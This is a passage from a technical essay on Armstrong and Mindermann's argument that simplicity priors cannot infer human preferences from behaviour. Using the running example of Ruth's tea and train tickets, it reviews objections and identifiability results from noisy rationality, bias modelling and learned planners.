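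The last row of the table also shows how wide a range of odds a difference of $c$ bits can allow. With $c = 30$, Proposition 8 is consistent with odds of about a billion to one in favour of the sensible pair over its reverse, or against it. If the two pairs have the same length, the odds are even, and an observer who relies on simplicity alone cannot tell whether to bring Ruth tea or keep it away from her.

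In the earlier example with five measurements, a sixth could still have ruled out the line that the prior favoured. But no observation of Ruth can rule out a degenerate pair or change the odds of $10^{51}$ to 1, because the degenerate pair and the sensible pair make the same predictions about everything she will ever do.

This also explains why the mathematical guarantees for simplicity priors don't help here. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), predictions made with such a prior deviate from the truth by an amount at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the truth. That is an excellent guarantee for predicting which ticket Ruth will buy tomorrow. But it limits only errors of prediction, and a forecaster can predict her choices perfectly while believing that she wants nothing at all.

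### Why sensible pairs are probably longer

Armstrong and Mindermann believe that real people are like Ruth in the 200-bit case, not the 20-bit case. Their Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, a sensible pair is not close in length to the shortest compatible pair. They support it with mostly qualitative arguments and do not claim to have proved it.

They begin with how much a sensible pair has to specify. The pair must determine how much reward Ruth loses in every situation by being short-sighted. That includes how heavily she discounts next week's savings on tickets compared with this evening's, whether she does the same at the supermarket, and whether she gets worse when she is in a hurry. Psychologists know of hundreds of biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts how much people will pay for something, and its strength varies between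 kinds of product. The pair also has to describe one particular person, so an average over many experimental subjects would not be enough.

People rarely notice how much information this takes, because judging each other feels easy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as getting along with others, can be extremely hard to program. They also take the recent discovery of many biases as a sign that people's intuitive grasp of rationality is worse than it seems.

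A pair can be long, however, simply because the person's behaviour takes a long time to describe. For the conjecture to hold, the sensible pair must contain a good deal of information that is not already in the policy. An earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper tried to make this precise with a function that measures how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

$$B(s) = R(s, \dot\pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a).$$

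For the indifferent and greedy pairs, $B$ is zero in every situation, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 in every situation, so a few bits are enough to describe it in each case. For a sensible pair, $B$ varies from one situation to another. If Ruth values tea at 0.8 and coffee at 0.4, $B$ is zero in the café. If she values the pass at 0.5 and the day ticket at 0.3, $B$ is −0.2 at the ticket machine.

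Suppose that each step in building the degenerate pairs, and the step of calculating the policy and $B$ from a pair, costs at most $C$ bits. The degenerate pairs then have at most $K(\dot\pi) + 4C$ bits. Now assume that describing the policy together with the sensible pair's $B$ takes more than $5C$ bits beyond the policy alone. Since the sensible pair yields both of them for at most $C$ extra bits,

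$$K(p,R) \ge K(\dot\pi, B) - C > K(\dot\pi) + 4C,$$

and the sensible pair is longer than all three degenerate pairs. This is a valid proof, but the assumption does nearly all the work. If some short program could calculate Ruth's $B$ from her policy, the assumption would be false. A referee, in the reports published by NIPS (2018), called it strong and unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. The published paper leaves the theorem out and presents the claim as a conjecture.

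In place of the theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that someone who knows the whole policy must still make many choices to reach one particular sensible pair. Their evidence is that people judging the same behaviour make these choices differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, which she attributed to different cultural conceptions of what a person is.

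People within one culture also disagree about which choices are rational. In the Allais paradox, a person first chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This pair of choices breaks a standard axiom of rational choice, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

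Such disagreements lead to different pairs for the same policy. An observer who thinks the common pattern is a mistake will put a bias into the planner, while one who thinks it is a reasonable dislike of giving up a sure fortune will put the value of certainty into the reward function. Both pairs describe the same choices, so the policy does not determine which is right, and a program for either pair must record in some form whether the pattern was treated as a mistake or a preference.

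If each such decision has two possible answers, 200 of them form a list of 200 bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* shows by a counting argument that at most about 1% of lists of a given length can be shortened by more than seven bits. But the argument applies to lists whose entries follow no pattern, and people's judgements of rationality may follow one. The more regular those judgements are, the fewer bits a sensible pair needs.

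The variety of human judgement also means that there may be very many sensible pairs, but adding their weights together helps only if they make up a large share of all pairs of the same length that fit Ruth's policy. In the illustration, $2^{170}$ sensible pairs of 1,200 bits would together weigh as much as one degenerate pair of 1,030 bits. But the same 200 extra bits could instead describe any of up to $2^{200}$ reward functions, and by Theorem 1 every one of these fits the policy when combined with the indifferent planner.

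A short program could let Ruth decide by looking up in her policy whether she would call the day tickets a mistake, but her answer depends on how she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig's 1983 finding that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values, and later work by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues on people's partial blindness to their own biases. Ruth may call the tickets a mistake after a conversation about money and a harmless convenience after one about freedom. The program would therefore need a rule for which conversation counts. That rule might be short, but it would have to come from outside the policy.

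Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that leads from behaviour to a sensible pair. Revealed preference theory is explicit enough to count as such a procedure, but it treats every choice as rational. Philosophers' proposals, such as adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree, remain vague and disputed. This appeal to history is the weakest part of the argument, because a short program can be very hard to find, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the long failure is only indicative.

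Later researchers do not always separate the conjecture from the propositions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that a bias towards simplicity is generally not enough to recover an agent's true preferences. That claim depends on Conjecture 9 as well as the two propositions, because if the sensible pair were the shortest one, always choosing the shortest pair would find it.

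## Objections to the simplicity result

A critic can question three assumptions in the case against simplicity. It assumes a programming language in which degenerate pairs are easy to build, it treats small differences in length as unimportant, and it relies on Conjecture 9, the unproved claim that sensible pairs are well above the minimum length. Several researchers have also designed methods that use a simplicity prior to help infer goals, and these methods need another source for the information that behaviour does not supply.

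### A language with a word for the right answer

Armstrong and Mindermann require that turning a pair into a degenerate or reversed one never takes more than $c$ extra bits. This rules out a language in which only the sensible pair has a short program, but a designer could meet the requirement and still get the answer she wants by adding one word to an ordinary language. The word stands for Ruth's sensible pair and can also appear inside longer programs. The sensible pair, which took 1,200 bits in the earlier illustration, now takes one bit. The indifferent pair, built from it as before, takes about 30 bits more. The instructions for building it are no longer than in the old language, so the new language is about as reasonable by this test. Proposition 7 still holds, because the degenerate pairs are within about 30 bits of the shortest pair. But the shortest pair is now the sensible one,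 and the prior can favour it over them by as much as a billion to one.

The test is therefore good enough for the two propositions but not for Conjecture 9, which is false in the new language. Defending the conjecture requires another reason to reject that language. An obvious one is that the designer had to know Ruth's sensible pair before defining the word, and so only moved 1,200 bits from the program into the dictionary. This complaint is fair, but it is about building in the answer and has little to do with simplicity.

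A language with short words for common human wants and mistakes is a milder case and harder to dismiss. It would shorten the descriptions of most people's sensible pairs, and it might be more natural for describing people than a language designed for arithmetic. But choosing it for that purpose would still be a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs such assumptions.

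One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference paper objected that the submitted draft set no upper bound on the constant $C$, and asked for one. The number of pairs that might be at least as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with $C$. With $C = 10$, the draft's allowance of $4C$ bits multiplies that number by about a trillion. The published paper still gives no upper bound.

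You can get a rough bound for a particular language by writing the constructions in it and counting the bits. Three lines of thirty characters, at eight bits a character, come to 720 bits. That is far more than the 30 bits in the illustration, and more than the 200 bits assumed there for Ruth's biases. But two hundred biases with a single ten-bit strength each would take 2,000 bits, and more if the strength of a bias varies between kinds of product. Conjecture 9 looks plausible on these figures, but the margin is too narrow to ignore the size of the constant.

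### What a few bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. But the proposition allows a gap of up to $c$ bits between a pair and its reverse, and under a simplicity prior even a few bits can be decisive. The table considers only Ruth's sensible pair, in which tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, and its reverse.

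| Bits by which the sensible pair is shorter | Probability of the reversed pair | Expected regret of serving tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.002 |

If $c$ is 10, Proposition 8 allows every row of this table, and also the rows that would result if the reversed pair were the shorter one. The proposition alone does not show that an observer who relies on simplicity has to guess. The observer has to guess only if the two lengths are equal or very nearly so.

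In a language where reversing a pair never changes its length, every compatible pair $(p, R)$ has a partner $(-p, -R)$ with exactly the same weight. Averaging the reward for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ over all compatible pairs gives

$$E[R(s,a)] = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{(p,R)} P(p,R)\,\big[R(s,a) + (-R(s,a))\big] = 0.$$

Tea and coffee both have an average reward of zero, and so does everything else a machine could do for Ruth, so there is no basis for choosing one action over another. This conclusion does not depend on Conjecture 9, because even if no pair were shorter than the sensible one, its partner would be equally short.

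A slight asymmetry in the language changes this. Suppose it has a built-in command for finding the highest value, and finding the lowest takes five more bits. If the sensible pair is the shortest, the machine will now serve Ruth tea and buy her the monthly pass. But if Conjecture 9 is right by a wide margin, the degenerate pairs dominate, and the greedy pair outweighs the anti-greedy one by $2^5$, or 32, to 1. Averaged over these two pairs, whatever Ruth does gets a reward of 31/33, or about 0.94, and everything else gets zero. The indifferent pair lowers that average but cannot change the ranking, so the machine copies Ruth and goes on buying day tickets. In such a language, the case against simplicity does rest on Conjecture 9.

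### Counting time, or limiting each half

Description length ignores how long a program runs, which seems to give the greedy pair an unfair advantage. To find the action with the highest reward, its planner checks whether Ruth would take each available action, running her whole policy again each time. If she has ten options, the pair takes about ten times as long to run as the policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and the other adds the running time itself:

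$$Kt = \ell(\alpha_p) + \ell(\alpha_R) + \log t, \qquad KT = \ell(\alpha_p) + \ell(\alpha_R) + t.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are the two programs, $\ell$ is their length, and $t$ is the time they take to run together. The measures minimise over all suitable programs. With a base-2 logarithm, running the policy ten times instead of once adds only about 3.3 to $Kt$. But if one run takes a million steps, the nine extra runs add nine million to $KT$, which would seem to rule out the greedy pair.

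By Proposition 10, the indifferent pair stays close to the minimum under both measures. Its planner does not use the reward function, so it runs as fast as the policy. No compatible pair can score much lower than the policy, for the same reason as in Proposition 7.

Armstrong and Mindermann save the greedy pair by letting planners read the source code of the reward function, where before they could use only its values. They write the reward function as a visible wrapper around the program for Ruth's policy. The new planner first checks whether its input has this form. If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and outputs the result. If not, it searches for the highest reward in the ordinary way. It gives the same outputs as the greedy planner for every reward function, but for the wrapped policy it takes barely longer than running the policy itself. The same method works for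 the anti-greedy pair.

The proof is only a sketch, and someone might reasonably object to planners that can read code. But the indifferent pair does not need such planners, and this one surviving degenerate pair is enough to defeat the proposal because its reward of zero is useless to a machine. Proposition 10 does not address whether the sensible pair stays well above the minimum when time counts.

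Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each is trivial in some degenerate pair. A more promising idea is to require the two to be about equally complex, which rules out all three standard degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that these pairs can be mixed. Suppose the planner outputs whatever Ruth does before noon, regardless of reward, and after noon picks the action with the highest reward, while the reward function gives 1 to whatever she does. The planner then encodes her morning behaviour and the reward function her afternoon behaviour, with a simple rule dividing the day. Moving the dividing line can shift complexity between the planner and the reward function in almost any proportion.

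They admit that this may not be the simplest pair to meet the requirement, but see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler. They also say that most suggestions of this kind come from a wish to escape the result, without a principled reason why wants and ways of pursuing them should be equally complex. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't rule out measures that nobody has proposed yet. Their conclusion that no form of simplicity seems sufficient extrapolates from the cases they tried.

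### Two theories that predict the same

Scientists also encounter theories that no observation can tell apart, and they rarely worry about it. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a rival theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. The angel theory is just as falsifiable as general relativity, since any observation that refuted one would refute the other. A physicist who thinks the angel theory is a thousand times less likely will still think so after any number of experiments. But she doesn't need to settle the matter, because an engineer could use either theory to keep a satellite in orbit.

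Scientists use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the existing data but predict different future observations, and between theories that make all the same predictions. In physics, usually only the first choice matters. Someone who infers preferences from a complete policy faces only the second, which matters a great deal here because it determines what a machine will do.

A commenter on the post gave two examples. A man drinks a lot of coffee because he cannot wake up without it, but would prefer to drink less. A machine that infers this preference will help him cut down. The same man has never tried heroin. If he did, he would be happy and would act as though he wanted more, so a machine could also infer that he wants heroin and that his abstinence is a mistake. Each inference fits all his behaviour when combined with a suitable account of his irrationality.

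Another commenter pointed out that the angels could matter to someone who cares about angels. She might act differently depending on which theory she believed, and would give something up to keep others from tampering with that belief, even though both theories make the same predictions. This makes the comparison more exact, because a choice between two such theories matters when someone's goal refers to the part on which they differ. Few people have goals that refer to angels, but a machine built to give Ruth what she wants has a goal that refers to her wants.

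Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper doubted that this matters much in practice. The reviewer wrote that engineers usually infer a reward function so that a machine can imitate an expert, and that the usual complexity penalties lead to good enough performance even though nobody expects them to recover the true reward. That is right as long as imitation is the aim. A machine can use the greedy pair without harm if it only has to reproduce Ruth's morning behaviour, but not if it has to correct her mistakes or serve her in an environment where she has never acted.

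The same reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The propositions are mathematical and don't require experiments, but the criticism does apply to Conjecture 9. How much information people's biases add to their behaviour is partly an empirical question, and Armstrong and Mindermann did not measure it.

### Methods that infer goals anyway

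Some researchers use a simplicity prior to infer goals and do get definite answers. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, set out to define preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world that contains only physics. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change their states according to a fixed rule. Nothing in the grid marks one pattern of cells as a person and another as a stone. For any pattern $s$ at a given time, Oesterheld computes the probability that it has the utility function $u$:

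$$P(u \mid s) \propto P(s \mid u)\,P(u).$$

He suggests a simplicity prior for $P(u)$. The other factor, $P(s \mid u)$, is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose to put $s$ there. For a given $u$, these probabilities add up to 1 over all patterns that could occupy the same cells. If almost any pattern would serve a goal, such as increasing disorder, each pattern gets only a small share, and the formula does not count disorder as something the pattern wants. The welfare of a pattern is the average of all utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, and the total welfare of a world is the sum over all patterns at all times.

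If a utility function that favours Ruth's drinking tea is as simple as one that favours her drinking coffee, the prior favours neither, and the answer depends entirely on $P(s \mid u)$. A rational agent who wanted her to drink coffee would be unlikely to have chosen someone who always orders tea. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Ruth loves coffee but reliably picks the wrong drink, because Oesterheld considers many utility functions but only one kind of planner. He is open about this assumption, which he links to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He also calls the two prior distributions in his formula ultimately subjective.

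Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system has a goal at all. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They start with even odds on the two descriptions and update them as they watch the system move. In their experiments, the system is a triangle in a maze with four coloured balloons. As a device, it reacts only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes some errors on the way. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means that a description predicted the path better.

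| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | more than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The slow route to the blue balloon shows that an agent need not be perfect. In the general version of the method, an agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Orseau and colleagues treat all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Values near 1 describe agents that nearly always avoid the best action, so the method appears to make no assumption about rationality.

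Ruth's café shows where the assumption enters. Say the menu has only tea and coffee, and she orders tea $T$ times in a row. The probability of this is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^T d\epsilon = \frac{1}{T+1} \quad \text{if she prefers tea}, \qquad \int_0^1 \epsilon^T d\epsilon = \frac{1}{T+1} \quad \text{if she prefers coffee}.$$

The two probabilities are equal, so even a thousand orders would leave the method at even odds between tea and coffee. If the menu also offers water, the method assumes that a coffee-lover who errs chooses at random between tea and water, so the second probability shrinks by a factor of $2^T$. After ten teas, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that Ruth prefers tea to coffee, although she has never ordered water. The method can infer her goal only because it assumes that mistakes are spread randomly across the wrong options. If the station also sold a weekly ticket, the method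 would treat Ruth's daily purchase of the same wrong ticket as strong evidence that she wants day tickets.

Orseau and colleagues also found a counterpart to Proposition 7. If the simplicity prior over devices ignores running time, it includes a short interpreter that can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device. Describing something as a device therefore never takes many more bits than describing it as an agent, just as the indifferent pair is never much longer than any other. They suggest counting running time to weaken this effect, but then everything may look like an agent, because the prior penalises a device's computation but not an agent's planning. To correct for this, they double the length of the goal in the prior, so that a 20-bit goal counts as 40 bits, but the line between agents and devices then depends partly on a number picked by hand.

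Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, starts from how successful an agent is. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of her talks, gives a formula for the intelligence of an agent $G$ relative to a utility function $U$. With logarithms to base 2,

$$g(G \mid U) = -\log \Pr_{\pi}\,[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G)\,],$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the utility that would result if a randomly drawn policy $\pi$ took the place of the agent's own. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, $g$ is 10. The probability that the agent has the utility function $U$ is then proportional to $2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)}$, so a goal gains a bit for each halving of the number of policies that serve it as well, and loses a bit for each bit of its description.

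This formula deals with two kinds of pair that a simplicity prior alone could not rule out. If a utility function is 20 bits long and only one random policy in $2^{50}$ serves it as well as Ruth does, its score is 50 − 20 = 30. The reversed utility function is about as short, but nearly every policy serves it at least as well as Ruth does, so $g$ is close to zero and the score is about −20. The odds favour the original over the reversed function by $2^{50}$ to 1. A utility function that rewards Ruth for doing exactly what she does gets a high $g$, but it is as long as a description of her policy. If shorter policies are more likely to come up in the random draw, the high $g$ and the extra length roughly cancel. The summary gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is, but that goal takes a great many bits to describe.

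The formula still relies on a rational planner, though a weaker one. It requires an agent to serve its goals better than chance, but not to choose the best action or to choose well every time. This requirement is a normative assumption about what it is to have a goal. Ruth wants to save money on the train, but she would save more if she tossed a coin each morning to choose between the two tickets. Under the formula, her purchases therefore count against her having that wish.

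The same question applies to more recent proposals, such as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (NeurIPS 2024), which defines a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A researcher models a system as a network of causes and effects, picks one variable as a decision and another as a possible utility, and measures how accurately the utility predicts the decision. Any such prediction needs an assumption about how the utility influences the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the assumption in maximum entropy methods of inverse reinforcement learning as being that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Since a reversed pair predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original, predictive accuracy can distinguish the two only if the measure excludes the reversed planner.

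*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes measuring an agent's intelligence before inferring its goals. The measure is how well the agent tends to achieve things that are useful for almost any final goal, such as gathering energy. An observer then compares equally intelligent agents and looks for the remaining differences. For example, a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible and one that makes as many staples as possible would gather energy in much the same way and differ mainly in what they produced.

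This procedure avoids assuming a utility function at the outset, though its author grants that the measure may still depend on the standard theory of rational choice. Intelligence and goals are also hard to separate, because a very impatient agent will gather few resources and so count as unintelligent. The observer can establish that Ruth is good at earning money and that she spends it on tea at the café. But to conclude that she wants tea, he must still assume that people spend their resources on what they want.

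In each method, the assumption of rationality picks out the goal, and the simplicity prior only helps to choose among the goals that assumption allows. This doesn't make the methods mistaken, because a rough assumption of rationality may be good enough for finding out where a triangle is heading.

### People who read each other well

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. A waiter who has served Ruth tea for a month will not wonder whether she hates it. If behaviour and a simplicity prior leave her preferences so uncertain, it seems odd that ordinary people infer them so easily.

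Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions.

One might object that the waiter knows from his own experience what it is like to want a drink, and assumes that Ruth is similar. This is probably part of the truth, but it supports the simplicity result. Watching Ruth could never show him that her wants lead to her orders in the same way that his wants lead to his, so the similarity he assumes is itself one of the priors.

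Agreement also does not show that the shared priors are correct. If everyone believed that people seek out what they hate, everyone would agree that Ruth hates tea. Seeing her smile when the tea arrives would not change their minds, because the smile is also behaviour, and they would interpret it using the same prior.

The agreement somewhat weakens the case for Conjecture 9, which rests partly on evidence that people disagree. Suppose that, apart from such disagreements, everyone used a single rule to infer wants from behaviour, and the rule took 10,000 bits to write down. A sensible pair would then be at most about 10,000 bits longer than the policy it explains, however complicated the person. A description of all of humanity would need to state the rule only once. The shared rule therefore limits how far sensible pairs can exceed the minimum length, but they would be the shortest only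 if the rule were about as short as the instructions for attaching a reward of zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not expect anyone to have to write out the whole rule. They consider simplicity too weak an assumption, and the assumption that people err only at random too strong, because it ignores biases. They hope that a few minimal assumptions between the two, with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

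## What assumptions about human rationality recover

If Ruth's planner can be anything, her behaviour fits every reward function, so researchers who want a definite answer restrict the planner. Some assume an exact formula for how people err. Others assume only that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and try to learn the rest from data. For the stricter assumptions, there are theorems about exactly how much of the reward function an observer can recover.

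### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It allows people to make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect after taking that action, including later rewards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best action.

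Suppose Ruth now orders tea on 88 days out of 100 and coffee on the other 12. The order has no later consequences, so $Q$ is the reward for the drink. She orders tea about 7.3 times as often as coffee, so $\beta$ times the difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 7.3, or about 2. If $\beta$ is 5, tea is worth about 0.4 more to her than coffee.

The old Ruth, who always ordered tea, would have revealed that she prefers tea but not by how much. A noisy Ruth who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 95% of the time reveals that her preference for coffee over water is about three times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a general version of this for people who compare short stretches of behaviour. If a person's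 comparisons follow the noisy formula with a known $\beta$, they determine the whole reward function, apart from rewards for events that cannot happen. If the person never errs, the comparisons may determine only how the person ranks those stretches.

Oddly, mistakes make a person's preferences easier to infer, but this result depends on mistakes of exactly this kind. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how large the gaps are, and that an observer needs unlimited data to learn the exact percentages.

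The formula also requires $\beta$ to be positive. With $\beta = -5$, Ruth would order tea on 88 days out of 100 if *coffee* were worth 0.4 more to her than tea. The observer can't learn the sign of $\beta$ from any number of orders, and so has to assume it.

### Present rewards and future value

Ruth's choice of train ticket is harder to interpret than her choice of drink because a monthly pass affects later mornings. Suppose she buys the day ticket on 88% of the mornings when she has no pass. She may dislike the large payment and see little use in a pass, or she may value having a pass highly but dislike the payment even more.

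Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how far this ambiguity goes. They use a version of noisy rationality in which people take their own later randomness into account. Let $v(s)$ be how much total reward a person expects from situation $s$ onwards, $\gamma$ her discount factor, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$. For any policy $\dot\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and for any function $v$ at all, exactly one reward function produces both:

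$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \dot\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s).$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, Ruth's purchases imply that

$$R(\text{day ticket}) - R(\text{pass}) = 2 + 0.9\,\big[v(\text{has a pass}) - v(\text{has none})\big].$$

If a pass adds nothing to her future, the day ticket is better by 2 at the moment of purchase. If a pass adds 1, the day ticket is better by 2.9, and if it adds 5, by 6.5. Her behaviour in this one environment fits all three.

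Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In a world with 100 situations and five actions in each, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each situation add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one value of $v$ for each situation.

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that on some mornings the railway announces that all passes will expire that night. Both purchases then lead to the same future, so $v$ cancels out. If Ruth buys the day ticket on about 95% of these mornings, the gap in immediate reward is about 2.9, and the observer can then work out from the ordinary mornings that having a pass is worth 1. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to an added constant. Observing two people with the same rewards but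 different discount factors can also determine it up to a constant. Amin and Singh, who assumed perfect choices, also had to leave the scale of the rewards open, whereas here the noise in Ruth's choices sets the scale.

This is a strong result, but it takes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as known, and $\gamma$ measures how far ahead Ruth looks. Her friends think she doesn't look far enough. If they are right and she ignores tomorrow completely, the announcement will make no difference to her, and she will buy the day ticket on 88% of both kinds of morning. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ will conclude that a pass is worth nothing to her, when in fact she would like the savings but never thinks about them. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning instead assume, without stating it, that everyone is short-sighted.

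### When the remaining ambiguity matters

In a single environment, Skalse and colleagues found, a noisily rational policy leaves two kinds of change to the reward function undetected. One is *potential shaping*, which replaces $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for any function $\Phi$ of the situation. It pays a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. This is the freedom Cao and colleagues found in $v$, and it is harmless to a machine that only wants the best policy, because shaping never changes which policy is best.

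The second kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Say one cup of tea in ten arrives cold at the café. Ruth may value hot tea at 0.8 and cold tea at −1, which averages 0.62. Or she may not care about the temperature and value every cup at 0.62. If she values coffee at 0.4, both versions predict the same orders, so a machine that serves her in this café can use either. In a café where half the cups are cold, the average for tea is −0.1 in the first version and 0.62 in the second. There, the machine should switch her to coffee only if the first version is true.

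Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. If an action's chances of leading to each outcome are different in the new environment, then for any average reward, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on outcomes. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by letting rewards depend only on the situation and the action, which means assuming that Ruth cares about ordering tea and not about how it arrives.

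The behaviour of someone who always chooses perfectly reveals much less about her reward function, because it is consistent with any reward function that makes her actions best.

### Inferring biases along with preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) kept the noisy formula but added two systematic errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where a higher $k$ means more impatience. With $k = 1$, \$100 today counts as 100 and \$110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the \$100. If both amounts are thirty days further away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the \$110, but once the thirty days have passed she switches to the \$100.

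In an example from Evans and colleagues, people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. The researchers explain Alice's path by supposing that she is *naive*, meaning that she does not foresee her own change of mind. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning that she foresees she would change her mind and avoids the shop for that reason.

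Their program goes through many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and naivety, and calculates how probable each is given the path. For Alice's path, it finds that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set off towards it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnuts.

The researchers then compared the program's conclusions with people's. When 120 subjects knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before, they gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a second experiment, 71 subjects explained a path in their own words without this background. The program and the subjects agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each path, but false beliefs and plain preferences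 now ranked above temptation. An example of a false belief is that Beth might have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. An observer who allows for more kinds of error can therefore infer less about preferences from a short path.

In the third experiment, a walker ate doughnuts on two days and went to the café on one. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 subjects agreed. A method that counted visits would have chosen the doughnuts. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, which puts the low end of the range below half. If each subject gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points.

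Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of a meal as what the walker really prefers, and the pull of the nearby doughnut as a bias. The paths do not show that this is right, though most of the subjects agreed with it and most people would too. Someone who thinks that a person's strongest desire at the moment of eating is her real one could use the same program, get the same probabilities and draw the opposite conclusion about which lunch to bring her. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as the standard for such programs among their priorities for further work.

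### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a natural next step is to learn the planner along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They trained the network to imitate a demonstrator, then adjusted the rewards until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

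Shah et al. (2019) knew that they could not learn both a demonstrator's rewards and its way of planning from behaviour without further assumptions, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1. They therefore assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps, and favoured simple planners. These assumptions still did not exclude the reversed pair, in which the planner minimises reward and the reward is the negative of the true one, so they tried two more. In one version, they told the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before it learned from the real demonstrations.

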